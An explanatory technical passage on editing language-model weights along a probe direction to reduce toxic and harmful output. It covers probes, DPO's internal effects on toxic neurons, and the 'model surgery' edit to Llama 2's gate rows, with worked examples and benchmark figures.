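# Editing a small set of language-model weights along a probe direction to suppress unwanted behaviour

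## How a behaviour can appear as a direction, and where weights act on it

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the predictions are good. Weight editing along a behaviour direction changes a model after training. A researcher finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with an unwanted behaviour, such as abusive text or compliance with harmful requests, uses it to choose which weights to edit, and changes them by a formula.

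People usually want this kind of edit when a model misbehaves in one respect but otherwise mostly suits them. The standard remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training by gradient descent on examples of good behaviour or on people's preferences between answers. Fine-tuning takes data, time and a lot of computer memory, and it can weaken unrelated abilities. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that owners also have to react quickly to new attacks and changed policies. They may want to withdraw a change just as quickly. Of the 27 methods without gradient descent in the survey, only one edits weights. The rest work on the prompt, on the model's internal activity while it runs, or on the choice of the next token. In tests of eight methods on four models, those that intervened inside the model improved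 truthfulness and reduced bias more than changes to the prompt did, but they often made the model less useful in general.

### The residual stream and the MLP

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state, which represents that token at a given layer. In Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, the hidden state has 4,096 entries. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's vector separately.

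Both blocks add their outputs to a running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. A block reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. Whatever one block adds stays in the stream until another block cancels it. So if an edit makes an early layer add less of some direction, later layers also receive less of it, unless a block in between makes up the difference.

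Many edits target the MLP. In its older form it has two matrices, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of interpreting them that later work has largely kept. In this reading, each row of the first matrix is a pattern that the layer compares with the incoming hidden state. The better the match, the more the layer adds of a corresponding vector from the second matrix. Each row and its corresponding vector make up a neuron. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 rows from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each row most, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every row. Geva and colleagues also found that hundreds of neurons were active at once in a typical layer, which makes it less likely that a single neuron is responsible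 for a behaviour.

Llama and many of its contemporaries use a gated MLP with three matrices. Shazeer introduced this variant in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). With $x$ for the hidden state (after a rescaling step), it is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big) = \sum_i \text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,d_i .$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the gate and up matrices, $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of the down matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function $\text{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. The gate row therefore controls how strongly neuron $i$ is on, the up row supplies a second factor, and $d_i$ is the vector the neuron writes.

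That second factor can be negative, so opening a neuron's gate increases the size of its effect without determining its sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) stresses that a neuron with its gate wide open may add its column to the stream in one context and subtract it in another.

### Finding the direction

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If abusive texts tend to land on one side of that space and ordinary texts on the other, some direction runs between the two groups. There are two common ways to find it.

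One is to train a behaviour probe, a linear classifier that takes hidden states as input. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, did it as follows. They ran labelled texts through Llama 2, took the hidden states at a chosen layer, and averaged them over all the tokens of each text to get one vector $\bar{x}$. They multiplied $\bar{x}$ by a matrix with two rows, one per label, which gives two scores, and turned the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

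$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\bar{x})=\frac{e^{w_1\cdot\bar{x}}}{e^{w_0\cdot\bar{x}}+e^{w_1\cdot\bar{x}}} .$$

Training then adjusts the two rows, leaving the language model unchanged, to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The probability depends only on the difference $w_1-w_0$, so the probe amounts to one direction in the space with a cut-off along it. On held-out texts, the probes were right 89.75% of the time for toxic comments, 96% for compliance with harmful requests, and 83.1% for negative emotion.

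The other way, the difference of means, needs no training. It is the average hidden state of texts that show the behaviour minus the average hidden state of a contrasting set, $\Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_0$.

The classifier's direction can differ from the difference of means because only the classifier accounts for how widely texts vary around their class average. Suppose hidden states have only two entries and the averages of the two classes differ by $(1,3)$. Within each class, the entries vary independently, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 9. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives the direction $(1,\tfrac{1}{3})$. This gives more weight to the first entry, which varies less, even though the classes differ more in the second. It also separates the classes better, with their averages about 1.4 standard deviations apart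 along this direction, compared with 1.1 along the difference of means.

### Why a good classifier is not enough

An edit needs a direction that the model uses, and a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the probe is trained separately from the model, so its accuracy measures what can be extracted from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses that information to make predictions. A toxicity probe, for example, might respond to punctuation common in angry writing, or to the topics that angry people write about.

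One can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the hidden state along it and seeing whether the output changes. Belinkov describes two such experiments with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model got better at sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues trained probes for properties such as part of speech and removed what the probes had found. Some properties that were easy for the probes to detect mattered little to the model's predictions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a related mismatch within a single run of a model, where a probe can recover which of two events causes the other, but the model's yes-or-no answer fails to express it.

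Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap more directly. In three models of 8 to 12 billion weights, they built a series of directions running from a variance-adjusted classifier to the plain difference of means. They tested each direction both as a detector and by adding it to the hidden states while the model ran. They scaled each addition to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best detectors were near the classifier end of the series, while the most effective directions for steering were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did, but for sentiment the two were about equal. These figures do not carry over directly to a weight edit, because the classifiers were computed from a formula rather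 than trained, and the experiments changed activations rather than weights. They are still a good reason to test a probe before basing an edit on it.

Wang and colleagues tested their direction by freezing the toxicity probe and retraining all of Llama 2's weights to raise the probe's classification loss, which pushes hidden states away from where the probe classifies them correctly. The rate of toxic continuations fell from 51.4% to 19.3% on one benchmark, but only from 79.1% to 74.8% on another. This is decent evidence that the direction is related to toxic output. It would be stronger with ability scores for the retrained model, which they do not give, because a model that has lost some fluency may also produce less recognisable abuse.

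An intervention needs a random direction as a control for the same reason. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed their three models towards "I don't know" on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the rate of such replies rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Pushes in random directions with an equal side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

### Reading, writing and projecting

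Assuming the direction is a good one, we can apply it at several places in the weights, with different effects. To illustrate, we use a toy case whose hidden state $x$ has two entries. The first entry measures the behaviour, so the direction is $t=(1,0)$, and the second stands for everything else. One ungated neuron has the reading row $r=(1,1)$ and the writing column $c=(1,1)$. It adds $(r\cdot x)\,c$ to the state when $r\cdot x$ is positive, and otherwise adds nothing. The table shows the state after the neuron has acted, for an input that carries the behaviour and for one that does not.

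| Change to the neuron | New weights | Result for input (2, 1) | Result for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (5, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Add −1 × t to the reading row | r = (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Add −2 × t to the writing column | c = (−1, 1) | (−1, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| Project t out of the writing column | c = (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 2) |

Changing the reading row alters when the neuron acts. The match $r\cdot x$ shifts by the edit strength times $t\cdot x$, so the edit doesn't affect inputs with no component along $t$. This selectivity makes the method attractive, but the second entry of the first input also drops from 4 to 2 because the neuron now writes less of everything. Whether a reading edit helps depends on what the neuron writes. The edit can either add or subtract the direction. Wang and colleagues, for example, add a probe to gate rows in Llama 2 to activate neurons that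 toxic text tends to leave inactive. Their explanation uses the two-matrix formula, which leaves out the up matrix, so it doesn't account for the possibility that some of those neurons then subtract their columns instead of adding them.

Changing the writing column alters the neuron's effect whenever it is active, on harmless and harmful inputs alike. If the edit is too strong, it overshoots, as in the table, where both inputs end up with a negative first entry.

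Projection has no strength parameter to set. It subtracts the part of the column that lies along the direction, $c' = c-(c\cdot t)\,t$ for a $t$ of length one, so the neuron can no longer move the state along $t$. The 2 already in the first input remains, because other parts of the model put it there. To keep a direction out of the stream entirely, an editor has to project it out of every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the initial token vectors. The same operation works for several directions at once, and one method uses it to remove a whole toxic subspace.

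### Two meanings of "small"

Papers on these methods often call their edits small, which may mean either that an edit changes few weights or that it has low rank.

The gate matrix in one layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 rows of 4,096 entries, about 45 million weights. Rewriting 512 rows changes 2.1 million weights, under 5% of the matrix. A rank-one update instead adds $\alpha\,a\,b^{\top}$, the product of an output direction $a$ and an input direction $b$, scaled by the edit strength $\alpha$. This generally changes all 45 million weights, although about 15,000 numbers are enough to specify the update. The update is small in the sense that it moves the matrix's output only along $a$, by an amount that depends only on the input's component along $b$. Projecting one direction out of a matrix is also a rank-one update.

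An edit can be small both in the number of weights it changes and in its rank. For example, adding the same probe vector to 512 rows is a rank-one update in which $a$ has a 1 for each chosen row and a 0 for every other. Neither kind of smallness limits the damage, since a rank-one update with a large enough $\alpha$ will ruin a model.

### Neighbouring methods

Activation steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. It is easy to switch off, but whoever runs the model has to apply it at every use. In its simplest form, it adds the same vector to every token's hidden state, regardless of the text.

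LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. This product has low rank, like many of the edits above, but it is learned by gradient descent on examples rather than calculated from a formula.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. People often combine DPO with LoRA, because DPO defines the training goal and LoRA restricts which parameters can change.

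Knowledge editing changes a single fact, such as which city a landmark is in, and is meant to leave neighbouring facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 with a rank-one update to one MLP output matrix. Behaviour edits use a similar technique, but they can't be tied to a definite subject as a fact edit can, because toxicity can appear in a sentence about anything.

### What the benchmarks measure

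Most of the results on toxicity use two datasets. To build the first, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. A model continues the first half, and Perspective API, an automatic service, estimates how likely a reader is to find the continuation rude or disrespectful. In the original procedure the model generates 25 continuations per prompt. The main figures are the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one such continuation for 48% of the prompts that were not themselves toxic. Later papers often use a harder subset and count differently, so their percentages are comparable only within a paper.

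The scorer is known to overrate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in African American English, so an edit could improve a model's score partly by making the model avoid certain topics. On a sample of GPT-2's output, the scores correlated at only 0.65 with Gehman and colleagues' own judgements. These experiments will soon be impossible to repeat exactly, because the scoring service will end on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

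ToxiGen covers hostility without swearing. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write its 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half are hateful and half are benign, and 98.2% of all the statements contain no slur or profanity. They built the dataset to train and test detectors, but researchers who edit models also use it to test generators. They show the model several hateful statements about one group and count how often the line it adds is also toxic. An edit that only suppresses offensive words should do well on RealToxicityPrompts and poorly on ToxiGen.

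The remaining tests measure damage from the edit. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects, with four options each, so guessing earns 25%. GSM8K consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems, and a model gets credit only if its final number is right. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B scores 41.7% on MMLU and 14.6% on GSM8K before editing. Because the GSM8K score starts so low, it can't fall far even if an edit harms the model's arithmetic.

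WikiText perplexity measures how badly a model predicts Wikipedia articles. It is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Llama 2 7B scores 6.10, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. A higher score after an edit is a sign of damage. None of these three tests would detect over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and Si and colleagues found that studies of training-free methods rarely check for it.

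## Toxic vectors in GPT-2, and what preference training does to them

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, introduced a method that later edits build on. They trained a toxicity probe, then used it to pick out the weights that push a model towards toxic text. They wanted to learn what DPO changes inside a model to make it less toxic, which required finding the toxic parts first, and they did not set out to edit those weights. Most of their work is on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights and an ungated MLP. Its scores are now only of historical interest, but the method carried over to larger models, as did a dispute about whether it finds the right neurons.

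### Ranking output vectors by similarity to a probe

Lee and colleagues used 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, training their probe on 90% of them and testing it on the rest. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state, averaged over each comment's tokens. It classified 94% of the test comments correctly.

The probe's weight vector $w$ has 1,024 entries, as many as GPT-2 Medium's hidden state and as many as the vector $d_i$ that each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. So $w$ and $d_i$ can be compared directly, by cosine similarity:

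$$\cos(d_i,w)=\frac{d_i\cdot w}{\|d_i\|\,\|w\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, which makes 98,304 output vectors to rank. Lee and colleagues ranked them by similarity to the probe direction and called the top 128 toxic vectors. They got similar results with other cut-offs.

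They then checked which words these vectors favour. At the end of its computation, the model scores each token $k$ by the dot product of the hidden state with that token's embedding $E_k$, and turns the scores into probabilities. If a neuron with activation $m$ adds $m\,d$ to the hidden state $x$, then

$$P(k\mid x+m\,d)\;\propto\;e^{E_k\cdot x}\;e^{m\,(E_k\cdot d)} .$$

With a positive $m$, the tokens with the largest $E_k\cdot d$ gain the most. For neuron 770 in layer 19, these are swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". For a vector in layer 12, they include "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and for one in layer 16, "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The formula covers only a vector's direct effect on the output. A vector from layer 12 also passes through eleven more layers, which may change its effect.

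Lee and colleagues also condensed the 128 vectors by singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of a set of vectors. The first direction promotes insults and swear words. The third promotes sexual words, nearly all of them about women, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model. Suppressing this direction might also make the model avoid writing about women.

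### Subtracting a vector during generation

Lee and colleagues tested whether the vectors matter by subtracting them one at a time from the last layer's hidden state, $x' = x-\alpha w$, while the model continued 1,199 prompts from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts. They chose the edit strength $\alpha$ so that perplexity rose about as much as it did under DPO. Their third measure, F1, measures the overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations.

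| GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the output vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Subtract the first direction of the decomposition | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

Subtracting the probe vector removes almost half of the measured toxicity, and subtracting even a single neuron's vector removes a third. The model then continues "Holy" with "Cow" or "Grail" where the original would swear. But the comparison doesn't include a control with a random vector scaled to give the same perplexity. The intervention is also rather shallow, because subtracting a fixed vector so close to the output works much like a fixed penalty on every token that resembles the probe, especially swear words. Wang and colleagues later used the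 subtraction as a baseline for their weight edit of Llama 2.

### What DPO left alone

For DPO, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia prompts. GPT-2's ordinary continuation was the preferred one, $y_+$. For the rejected one, $y_-$, they used PPLM, a method that pushes a model's activations towards whatever a given classifier detects. The classifier was their own toxicity probe, so some agreement between DPO's effect and the probe direction may be built into the data. Training lowers the loss

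$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen copy, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the copy holds the model back.

Preference training barely changed the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues compared every parameter before and after training and found cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout. However, the toxic neurons' average activation fell, measured over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts. A neuron's activation depends on its reading row and the hidden state, and the rows had barely changed, so the hidden states must have shifted.

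The hidden states at layer 19 had shifted in a consistent direction, out of the region where the toxic neurons switch on. The shift came from tiny changes to many output vectors in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed the opposite way, but they still produced the shift because most neurons are off at any moment, and GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value instead of zero. If an output vector changes by −0.01 along the direction of the shift and its neuron has an activation of −0.1, the hidden state moves by +0.001 in that direction. A thousand such neurons move it by 1. No single weight has to change much, as one would expect from a loss that penalises departures from the frozen copy.

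In Llama 2 7B, the toxic vectors also stayed in place, but Lee and colleagues found no such shift. Instead, both the gate and the up factor of the toxic neurons fell. The toxicity score dropped from 0.359 to 0.138, and perplexity rose from 6.10 to 6.59. F1 fell from 0.227 to 0.194, whereas it did not fall in GPT-2.

The obvious next step would be to edit the toxic neurons directly, and Lee and colleagues raise the idea of training only the weights that produce the unwanted output. Whether that could match DPO depends on how much of DPO's effect comes from changes to those neurons. Their activation falls after DPO, but thousands of other neurons change too, so the fall doesn't show how much of the effect they account for.

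### How much the most toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 Medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion weights to measure how much of DPO's effect comes from lowering the activations of toxic neurons. For each model, they trained a probe and ran DPO on the same 24,576 pairs. They then generated text from the original model with the activations of the 256 neurons most similar to the probe set to their average values after DPO, a procedure called activation patching. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those activations, the patched model's output should have been hardly more toxic than the DPO model's.

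Patching the 256 neurons reproduced less than a quarter of DPO's toxicity reduction in all four models: 23.9% in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Patching a narrower selection, of neurons with at least one toxic word among their ten nearest tokens, reproduced 19.7% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the others.

The share of the effect that the toxic neurons explain depends on the method. An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, switched these neurons off and got 31.8%. Another, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, summed projections onto the probe and got 4.9%. All of these figures leave most of the effect unexplained.

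To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how far each neuron's contribution along the probe had moved. Since the output vectors hardly change, this is roughly

$$\Delta_i\approx\big(m_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}\big)\,\frac{d_i\cdot w}{\|w\|},$$

which is positive when the neuron now writes less toxicity. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive value, depending on the model, and the remainder wrote more toxicity than before. DPO's benefit is the small difference between two large opposing sums.

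Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. In all four groups, activations fell for vectors that point towards toxicity and rose for those that point away. The formula gives a neuron a positive $\Delta_i$ only if its activation moved this way, so the pattern follows from how the neurons were selected and is not a discovery about DPO. Across all neurons, they found no correlation between the change in activation and similarity to the probe (at most 0.004 in any model), and they describe the changes as largely random.

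In GPT-2, patching the roughly 4,000 helpful neurons with a toxic vector and a positive activation reproduced 41% of DPO's reduction. Adding some 29,000 neurons with negative activations and vectors that point away from toxicity raised this to 98%. In Llama 3.1, patching even the roughly 61,000 neurons in the first group reproduced only 3% of the reduction, and it took all four groups, some 239,000 neurons, to reach 85%.

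### Editing half the neurons along the probe

Picking the helpful neurons requires a DPO model to compare with. Yang and colleagues also tried an edit of the activations that needs only the probe. For each chosen neuron,

$$m_i' = m_i-\alpha\,\text{sign}(d_i\cdot w)\,|m_i| ,$$

so every change, whatever the sign of the activation, reduces what the neuron writes along the probe. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01, a change of 1%, and applied it to the 55% of neurons in each group that ranked highest by similarity to the probe. The table gives toxicity scores from Detoxify, an automatic classifier, which are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' scores from Perspective API.

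| Model | Unchanged | 256 neurons patched | Probe subtracted at the last layer | DPO | 55% of neurons edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

The edit matches or beats DPO on toxicity in every model, with almost no rise in perplexity. It does lower F1, which fell from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.221 under DPO. DPO was a weak baseline for perplexity, which it roughly doubled in Llama 3.1, from about 7 to 15. A better-tuned DPO run might have kept the model more fluent, though it's hard to guess how that would have affected its toxicity score.

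The method also works without a probe. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the average embedding of five swear words minus that of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks". With 60% of neurons edited, toxicity fell to between 0.16 and 0.26 in the four models. This suggests that much of what the method suppresses is swearing. Neither study reports results for hostile text without swear words, such as ToxiGen's.

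The edit clearly lowers toxicity scores, but two other results suggest that the reason may not be the stated mechanism, in which many small pushes along one direction add up. When Yang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ fivefold and edited 50% of the neurons instead of 55%, toxicity fell less in all four models, although the neurons they dropped were the least aligned with the probe. When they chose the 55% with the smallest activations, for which a 1% change should be negligible, GPT-2's score fell further, to 0.111.

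There is a separate, theoretical case for expecting a single direction to imitate DPO. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO works as low-rank steering and doesn't rewrite what the model believes. The starting point, as *MetaSteer* (2026) restates it, is an identity for two candidate next tokens after the same prompt:

$$\log\pi(y_+)-\log\pi(y_-)=h\cdot(E_{y_+}-E_{y_-}),$$

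where $h$ is the final hidden state. It holds exactly, because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. To favour one token over the other, training therefore has to move $h$ along the difference of their embeddings. For the change that training actually makes to the activations, however, *MetaSteer* relies on a local linear approximation. Real training also involves thousands of token pairs, each with its own difference vector. For swearing these vectors probably have a lot in common. Compliance with harmful requests has no such characteristic vocabulary, so one direction near the output is less likely to be enough.

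### Choosing neurons by how much they change

Choosing neurons differently may reduce the number needed. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied harmful answers instead of toxic continuations, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They ranked neurons by the root-mean-square difference between their activations before and after DPO, measured over generated text. Then, as the pre-DPO model generated text, they replaced the top-ranked neurons' activations at every token with those from the DPO model. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, 3 to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of DPO's gain in safety. Doing it for the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

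These neurons would have been hard to find with Lee and colleagues' method, since the tokens their output vectors promote are unrelated to safety. The 3 to 6% figure also makes the result look better than it is, because the replacement activations come from a complete DPO model and so carry the effects of changes elsewhere in it. Identifying the neurons also requires running DPO first.

Someone editing weights without training can easily choose them by their similarity to a probe, but this method would have missed most of the neurons behind DPO's effect. Such an edit could still work, because the patching experiments moved the 256 toxic neurons only as far as DPO had, and an editor can move them much further. In GPT-2, switching toxic neurons off accounted for more of the reduction in toxicity than patching did. However, a stronger edit to a few neurons also disturbs whatever else they do.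 The alternatives are to change many more neurons, including those that write against toxicity, or to remove the toxic direction from every matrix that writes it.

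## Adding a toxicity probe to one per cent of Llama 2's weights

An edit called model surgery changes 16,384 of Llama 2 7B's 352,256 MLP neurons. It alters which text they respond to but leaves their output weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues released the method in 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. In their tests, it cut toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts by nine-tenths with little loss of general ability, and it beat DPO on both toxicity benchmarks. Surprisingly, the edit makes the chosen neurons respond more strongly to toxic text.

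### From labelled comments to edited rows

The edit starts from the two-row toxicity probe, whose rows are $w_0$ for non-toxic text and $w_1$ for toxic text. Wang and colleagues trained it in nine passes through a dataset of online comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. They used the first 100 tokens of each comment and the hidden states from the last of Llama 2's 32 layers.

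The probe correctly classified 91.36% of the training comments and 89.75% of the held-out ones. Its losses were similar for toxic comments (0.259) and the rest (0.243), so it was not simply labelling every comment "non-toxic", which would score about as well if nine in ten test comments were harmless. A loss of 0.259 means that the probe typically gives the correct label a probability of $e^{-0.259}$, or 77%.

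The next step compares the toxic row with every gate row $g_i$ in the model. The measure is cosine similarity, as in Lee and colleagues' ranking, but they compared the probe with the vectors that neurons write, whereas the gate rows control when neurons switch on. Wang and colleagues kept the 16,384 gate rows with the most negative similarity, an average of 512 per layer. To each of these they added the same multiple of the probe:

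$$g_i' = g_i+\alpha\,w_1,\qquad \alpha=1.08 .$$

The edit changes about 67 million weights, or 1% of the model. It consists of 32 rank-one updates, one per layer, that share one input direction. Anyone with the original model can reproduce it from about 20,000 numbers (the probe, the positions of the edited rows and the edit strength). They can undo it, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the same vector from those rows.

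The value 1.08 means little on its own because the formula does not scale the probe to a standard length. A probe trained for longer usually has larger weights, so the same $\alpha$ would move the rows further. Such a precise value also looks like the result of a search. If that search used the benchmark prompts, the scores somewhat understate the model's toxicity.

The probe describes hidden states at the end of the network, but the edit adds it to gate matrices in all 32 layers, which read the residual stream at earlier points and after a rescaling step. Wang and colleagues argue that because the residual stream carries each layer's result forward, a direction should mean roughly the same thing in neighbouring layers. This is harder to assume for layers as far apart as 2 and 32. But a probe taken from the middle of the network reduced toxicity about as much, so the approximation can't be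 too bad in practice.

### Opening neurons that toxic text leaves shut

Toxic text activates some neurons in an MLP block and leaves others inactive. Deactivating the neurons that contribute to the toxicity can make the block's output less toxic, and so can activating inactive neurons that add something else to the output. Wang and colleagues chose to activate inactive neurons because this worked better in their experiments.

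A gate row that points away from the toxic direction tends to have a negative dot product with the hidden states of toxic text, which keeps the neuron nearly off. The edit adds $\alpha\,(w_1\cdot x)$ to this product, so the gate opens further as the probe's toxicity score rises.

Take a hidden state with two entries, the first of which measures toxicity. The probe is $(1,0)$, the gate row is $(-0.6,\,0.2)$, and $\alpha$ is 1, so the edited row is $(0.4,\,0.2)$.

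| Input | Gate's input before | SiLU output before | Gate's input after | SiLU output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, (2, 0.5) | −1.1 | −0.27 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Neutral, (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Opposite of toxic, (−2, 0.5) | 1.3 | 1.02 | −0.7 | −0.23 |

The edit moves the neuron from nearly off to clearly on for the toxic input, but has no effect on the neutral input because that input has no component along the probe.

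The last row of the table shows a side effect that the usual explanation of the method omits. The chosen neurons are the ones most likely to be active on text at the opposite end of the probe direction from toxicity, and the edit turns them off on that text. How often this matters depends on where ordinary text lies along that direction. The probe has no constant term, so its cut-off is at zero, and text it confidently classifies as harmless must lie on the negative side, unlike the neutral input in the example, which is at zero.

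Wang and colleagues report some evidence that the edit has little effect on other tasks. The cosine similarity between the probe and the average hidden state was 0.02 for GSM8K's arithmetic problems. It was 0.07 for both BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and TydiQA, which asks questions about passages in several languages. They describe the probe and these hidden states as almost perpendicular, and find that the chosen neurons behave much as they did before the edit on arithmetic prompts.

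Cosine similarities of 0.07 are small but not negligible, because two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of only about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.016. The edit also lowered scores more on the two tests with the larger overlap. BBH fell by 1.3 points and TydiQA by 2.5, while GSM8K fell by 0.2. This is what one would expect if the overlap caused the drops, though three tests are too few to establish a pattern and GSM8K had little room to fall.

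The example also exaggerates how closely the gate row opposes the probe, giving them a cosine similarity of −0.95. A real gate row has 4,096 entries and responds to much besides toxicity. Wang and colleagues show that their chosen rows oppose the probe more than chance would explain, but some of these rows will still have been active on a given toxic sentence before the edit because of the sentence's other content.

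### Which of the probe's two rows

The published formula adds a vector called $W$ without specifying which of the probe's two rows it stands for. The choice decides what the edit does, because training drives the two rows in opposite directions. For a comment with label $y$ (1 if toxic, 0 if not), to which the probe gives a probability $P$ of being toxic, the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(P-y)\,\bar{x},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_0}=-(P-y)\,\bar{x} .$$

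Each training step therefore moves the rows by equal amounts in opposite directions. If they start out small, they end up nearly opposite.

If an editor mistakenly used $w_0$ instead of $w_1$, picking the gate rows most opposed to $w_0$ and adding it to them, the result would be almost the same as subtracting $w_1$ from the rows most aligned with it. The edit would then shut off neurons that respond to toxic text. This approach is more intuitive, but Wang and colleagues tested it separately and found it much less effective.

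The paper's description suggests that the added vector is the probe's toxic row. It treats the vector as the typical direction of hidden states in toxic text, and says that the edit activates neurons that such text leaves inactive. Consistent with this, activations in the chosen rows rise markedly on toxic prompts after the edit, whereas adding the non-toxic row should have lowered them.

### What an opened neuron writes

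Opening a neuron's gate on toxic text helps only if the neuron's output then reduces toxicity, and the selection method doesn't check this. Wang and colleagues looked only at gate rows, and their derivation leaves out the up matrix. *Prox* (2026) lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 as using the same gated design, so this gap in the explanation also affects newer models.

In the full formula, a neuron contributes $\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,d$. Suppose the neuron in the example writes along $d=(-1,0)$, directly away from toxicity, and receives the toxic input. If the up factor $u\cdot x$ is 1, the edit changes the neuron's contribution to the toxic entry from +0.27 to −0.64, as intended. If the up factor is −1, the edit changes the contribution from −0.27 to +0.64, making the hidden state more toxic.

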